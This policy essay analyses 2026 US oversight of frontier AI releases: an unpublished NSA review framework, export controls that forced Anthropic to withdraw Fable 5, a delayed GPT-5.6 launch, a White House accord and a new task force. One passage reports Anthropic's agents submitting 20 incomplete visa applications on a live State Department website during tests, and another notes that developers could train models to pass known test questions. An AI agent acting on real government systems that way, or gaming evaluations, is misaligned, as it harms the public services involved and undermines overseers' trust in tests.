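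The largest developers knew more about the release rules than the public did. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the rules. A start-up that doesn't know the threshold for review can't tell whether its next model will cross it, or budget for the delay if it does.

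The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists uncertainties about which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety because AISI often tests American models before release. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before the September launch, so the framework probably does not ban such sharing altogether, though it could still restrict the timing or require permission.

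It makes sense to keep parts of a test secret, because developers could train a model to pass known questions and attackers could learn from the hacking scenarios. But neither reason applies to the basic procedure, such as how long the NSA has to designate a model, what a company should do if it disagrees, or what counts as failing the test.

The civilian programme also became less open. According to Tillipman, the Wall Street Journal reported about a week after Trump signed the order that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. CAISI continued testing internally.

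### From September to December

In September the administration turned to what companies do before release. Under the White House accord of 29 September, companies should monitor models during training as well as deployment, assign an internal team to check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have independent board members review the results, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

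Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord's "self-policing" with the June order and concludes that the White House had apparently changed direction. But the two measures can coexist, because the order covers access to a model before release and the accord covers a company's internal controls. The administration did not withdraw the framework when it signed the accord, so companies had both voluntary commitments on internal controls and an unpublished procedure for release.

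A new task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting on 15 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which has 120 days to report to the president. The report should cover standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the dangers of excessive regulation, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

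The task force is also considering whether to make developers report incidents. Clayton wants the public to know that government is "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during tests. Clayton expects the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department to punish wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Both agencies enforce existing laws, most of which Congress wrote without AI in mind.

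On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed the accord and announced deadlines for some of its promises. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make it easier to check whether the companies are keeping these promises, but they don't make the accord easier to enforce.

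### Whether this was licensing

The administration denies having created a licensing regime and can cite the clause in its order as support. Critics from different political camps think it created one in practice.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that no single step amounted to licensing but argues that together they did, because the government decided which standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. It calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order signed ten days before. The controls contradicted the spirit of the order more than its text, which left agencies' other powers intact. Conner wrote both this article and the Lawfare piece on the framework, so they are not independent opinions.

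A Foundation for American Innovation post of 26 June describes the order as "de facto involuntary licensing" and treats the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Within two weeks of the post, Fable 5 had returned and OpenAI had received approval for GPT-5.6, so the administration was willing to approve releases. But because it approved both models without a published standard, other developers could not tell what their own models would need for approval.

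Tillipman expects government contracts to make the review compulsory. An agency could first give bidders extra credit for taking part, then make participation a condition of bidding. The government's security scheme for cloud services followed a similar path. It began as guidance, became a requirement in practice and was later written into law. Contractors may pass such conditions on to their suppliers, so a developer that never deals with the government could face them through its customers. This convincingly explains how a voluntary review could outlast the administration that created it, but it does not explain the events of June, when the government used export controls to achieve in an evening what might have taken years through contract terms.

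Just Security argues that companies volunteer because the biggest developers help to write the rules and choose the trusted partners, which lets them shut out competitors with the government's help. The preview of the framework fits this account, since the big companies saw it and most open-source developers did not. Anthropic's experience fits less well, because it is a leading developer and still lost its best product for almost three weeks. Large companies may benefit from the arrangement overall, but they can't rely on it to protect them.

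ICLE was the most favourable to the order, praising it on the day of signing for rejecting a "federal permission slip" for every model. But its director of innovation policy, Kristian Stout, warned that the review could "grow teeth later". He cited two 1990s policies, the Clipper Chip (a plan for encryption that officials could unlock) and export controls on encryption, as examples of security rules that can hold back innovation and protect established companies. Stout also doubted that every new model needed review, because models seemed to improve gradually at finding software flaws. Later tests weaken that argument, because GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

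The Cato Institute worries about "jawboning", in which officials use informal threats to get what they could not lawfully order. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and a vice chair of the task force, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. After that, a developer could hardly treat a government request as optional.

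In 2026, a developer in the United States could lawfully launch a model without asking anyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so the country did not have licensing in the strict sense. But the government had the power to intervene in individual cases, and its threat to do so was credible. For a large developer with foreign customers and staff, that can feel much like licensing. A smaller developer might never hear from the government, whereas a licence would at least tell it whether it was allowed to release its model.

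### The case for acting without a new law

The administration's best defence is that it could not wait for Congress. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were introduced in the House on 23 July, six weeks after Fable 5 went on sale, and neither had become law by December. If officials had good evidence that the model would help people attack hospitals or power stations, leaving it available for six months would have been irresponsible. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

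This defence is stronger for the evening of 12 June than for the months that followed. An official may need to act on incomplete evidence and explain later, but by 1 July both models were returning to use and the government could have described the problem without helping anyone exploit it. Officials had 60 days to write the framework, so it was not an emergency measure. The FRONTIER Act would allow immediate suspension under a stated standard, which shows that the government can act quickly without keeping its rules secret.

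Export controls were also poorly suited to the danger because they distinguish people by nationality. By themselves, they would have stopped a Canadian engineer from using Fable 5 to repair a hospital's software but let an American criminal use it. The criminal lost access only because Anthropic switched off the model for everyone.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality. A company that could check nationality reliably might respond to a similar future order by excluding foreigners and continuing to serve Americans. The government would then need a different power to protect people from domestic misuse.

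### How quickly a model can be withdrawn

The events of June showed that the government could get a hosted model withdrawn quickly after its release. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, yet it cut them off within hours of receiving the government's letter. The government relied on a company that controlled the weights, obeyed the order and had been selling the model for only three days. It needed no new agency and no technical means of shutting down the model itself.

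Withdrawing an established model or published weights would be harder, and a quick withdrawal is little evidence that officials chose the right model. The government helped test Fable 5 before its launch and did not stop it, then changed its mind two days later after hearing new concerns. If officials had been required to make a decision at a fixed point before release, they would have had to say whether they had doubts while Anthropic could still delay the launch without cutting off any users.

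The GPT-5.6 launch was closer to that approach. OpenAI told the government about its plans, officials asked for a narrower launch, and the public got the model later. Delaying the release was less disruptive than withdrawing a model the public already had, though neither followed a public procedure.

### The five features of public oversight

The order, the export controls and the request to OpenAI worked differently, so each needs its own score.

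| Feature | Order and framework | Export controls on Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop a release | No | Yes, through foreign nationals' access | No, but OpenAI complied |
| Known standard | No | No | No |
| Access to evidence | Yes, if the developer agrees | Partly, through testing before launch | Partly, through OpenAI's preview |
| Published reasons | None required | None in any detail | None in any detail |
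| Means of challenge | No rights enforceable under the order | No clear route | Negotiation |

The government did best on authority and access to evidence, but it did worse than the companies it supervised on standards and reasons. Anyone can read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and compare it with what the company does, while only a small group can do the same with the government's framework.

Tillipman proposes improving the standard without exposing the tests. CAISI would publish a common method and approve independent testers, and the NSA would supply classified threat information in a confidential annex. Developers, Congress and the courts could then understand what it means for a model to be covered. CAISI would need more money and a firmer legal basis, which only Congress can provide.

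The courts offer some protection, so the Cato Institute goes too far in claiming that a company cannot go to court when officials withhold their reasons. In a separate dispute, Anthropic sued over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, one court permanently blocked a key designation on constitutional and procedural grounds, but an appeals court upheld another. Lawsuits take months, however, while the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. A company in that position will usually get its product back sooner by negotiating than by suing, and a judge may never examine the evidence.

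People who would bear the risk of a release had even less influence. They could not find out why the government was satisfied with GPT-5.6 in July, or object if they thought it had approved the model too soon.

### The risk of political abuse

Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration when the government imposed the export controls. It had asked the Pentagon not to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary announced the supply-chain designation, as Harris and Cho recount. Less than four months later, the government made the company withdraw its best models.

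The sequence is weak evidence of revenge, although it looks suspicious. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, raised the concern about safeguards. Officials tried persuasion first, and they lifted the controls after Anthropic made changes. They also delayed a launch by OpenAI, which had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. Officials gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request, but GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale and OpenAI did as they asked.

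The Center for American Progress describes what a less restrained government could do with the same powers. It could give the Republican Party access to a new model before an election, as a trusted partner, and exclude the Democrats. It could delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Or it could privately demand, before a model's release, that the model be made to give politically favourable answers. These cases are hypothetical, but because the rules are unpublished, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if one happened.

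Some officials now hold several kinds of power over the companies. Michael ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon in the same interview in which he threatened export controls, according to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. He also leads the task force's committee on reporting and response, which is developing ways for laboratories to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks. A developer that finds a flaw in its own model would report it through a system designed by an official who influences military contracts and has threatened to restrict its products. Some developers will report promptly for fear of being caught hiding something, but others may decide to search less thoroughly for flaws.

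Secrecy also hurts officials who act honestly. If the evidence against Fable 5 was strong, publishing a summary would have countered the suspicion of revenge and shown other developers what to fix. Without that summary, the administration's supporters and critics must judge the decision mostly by their existing opinions of the president.
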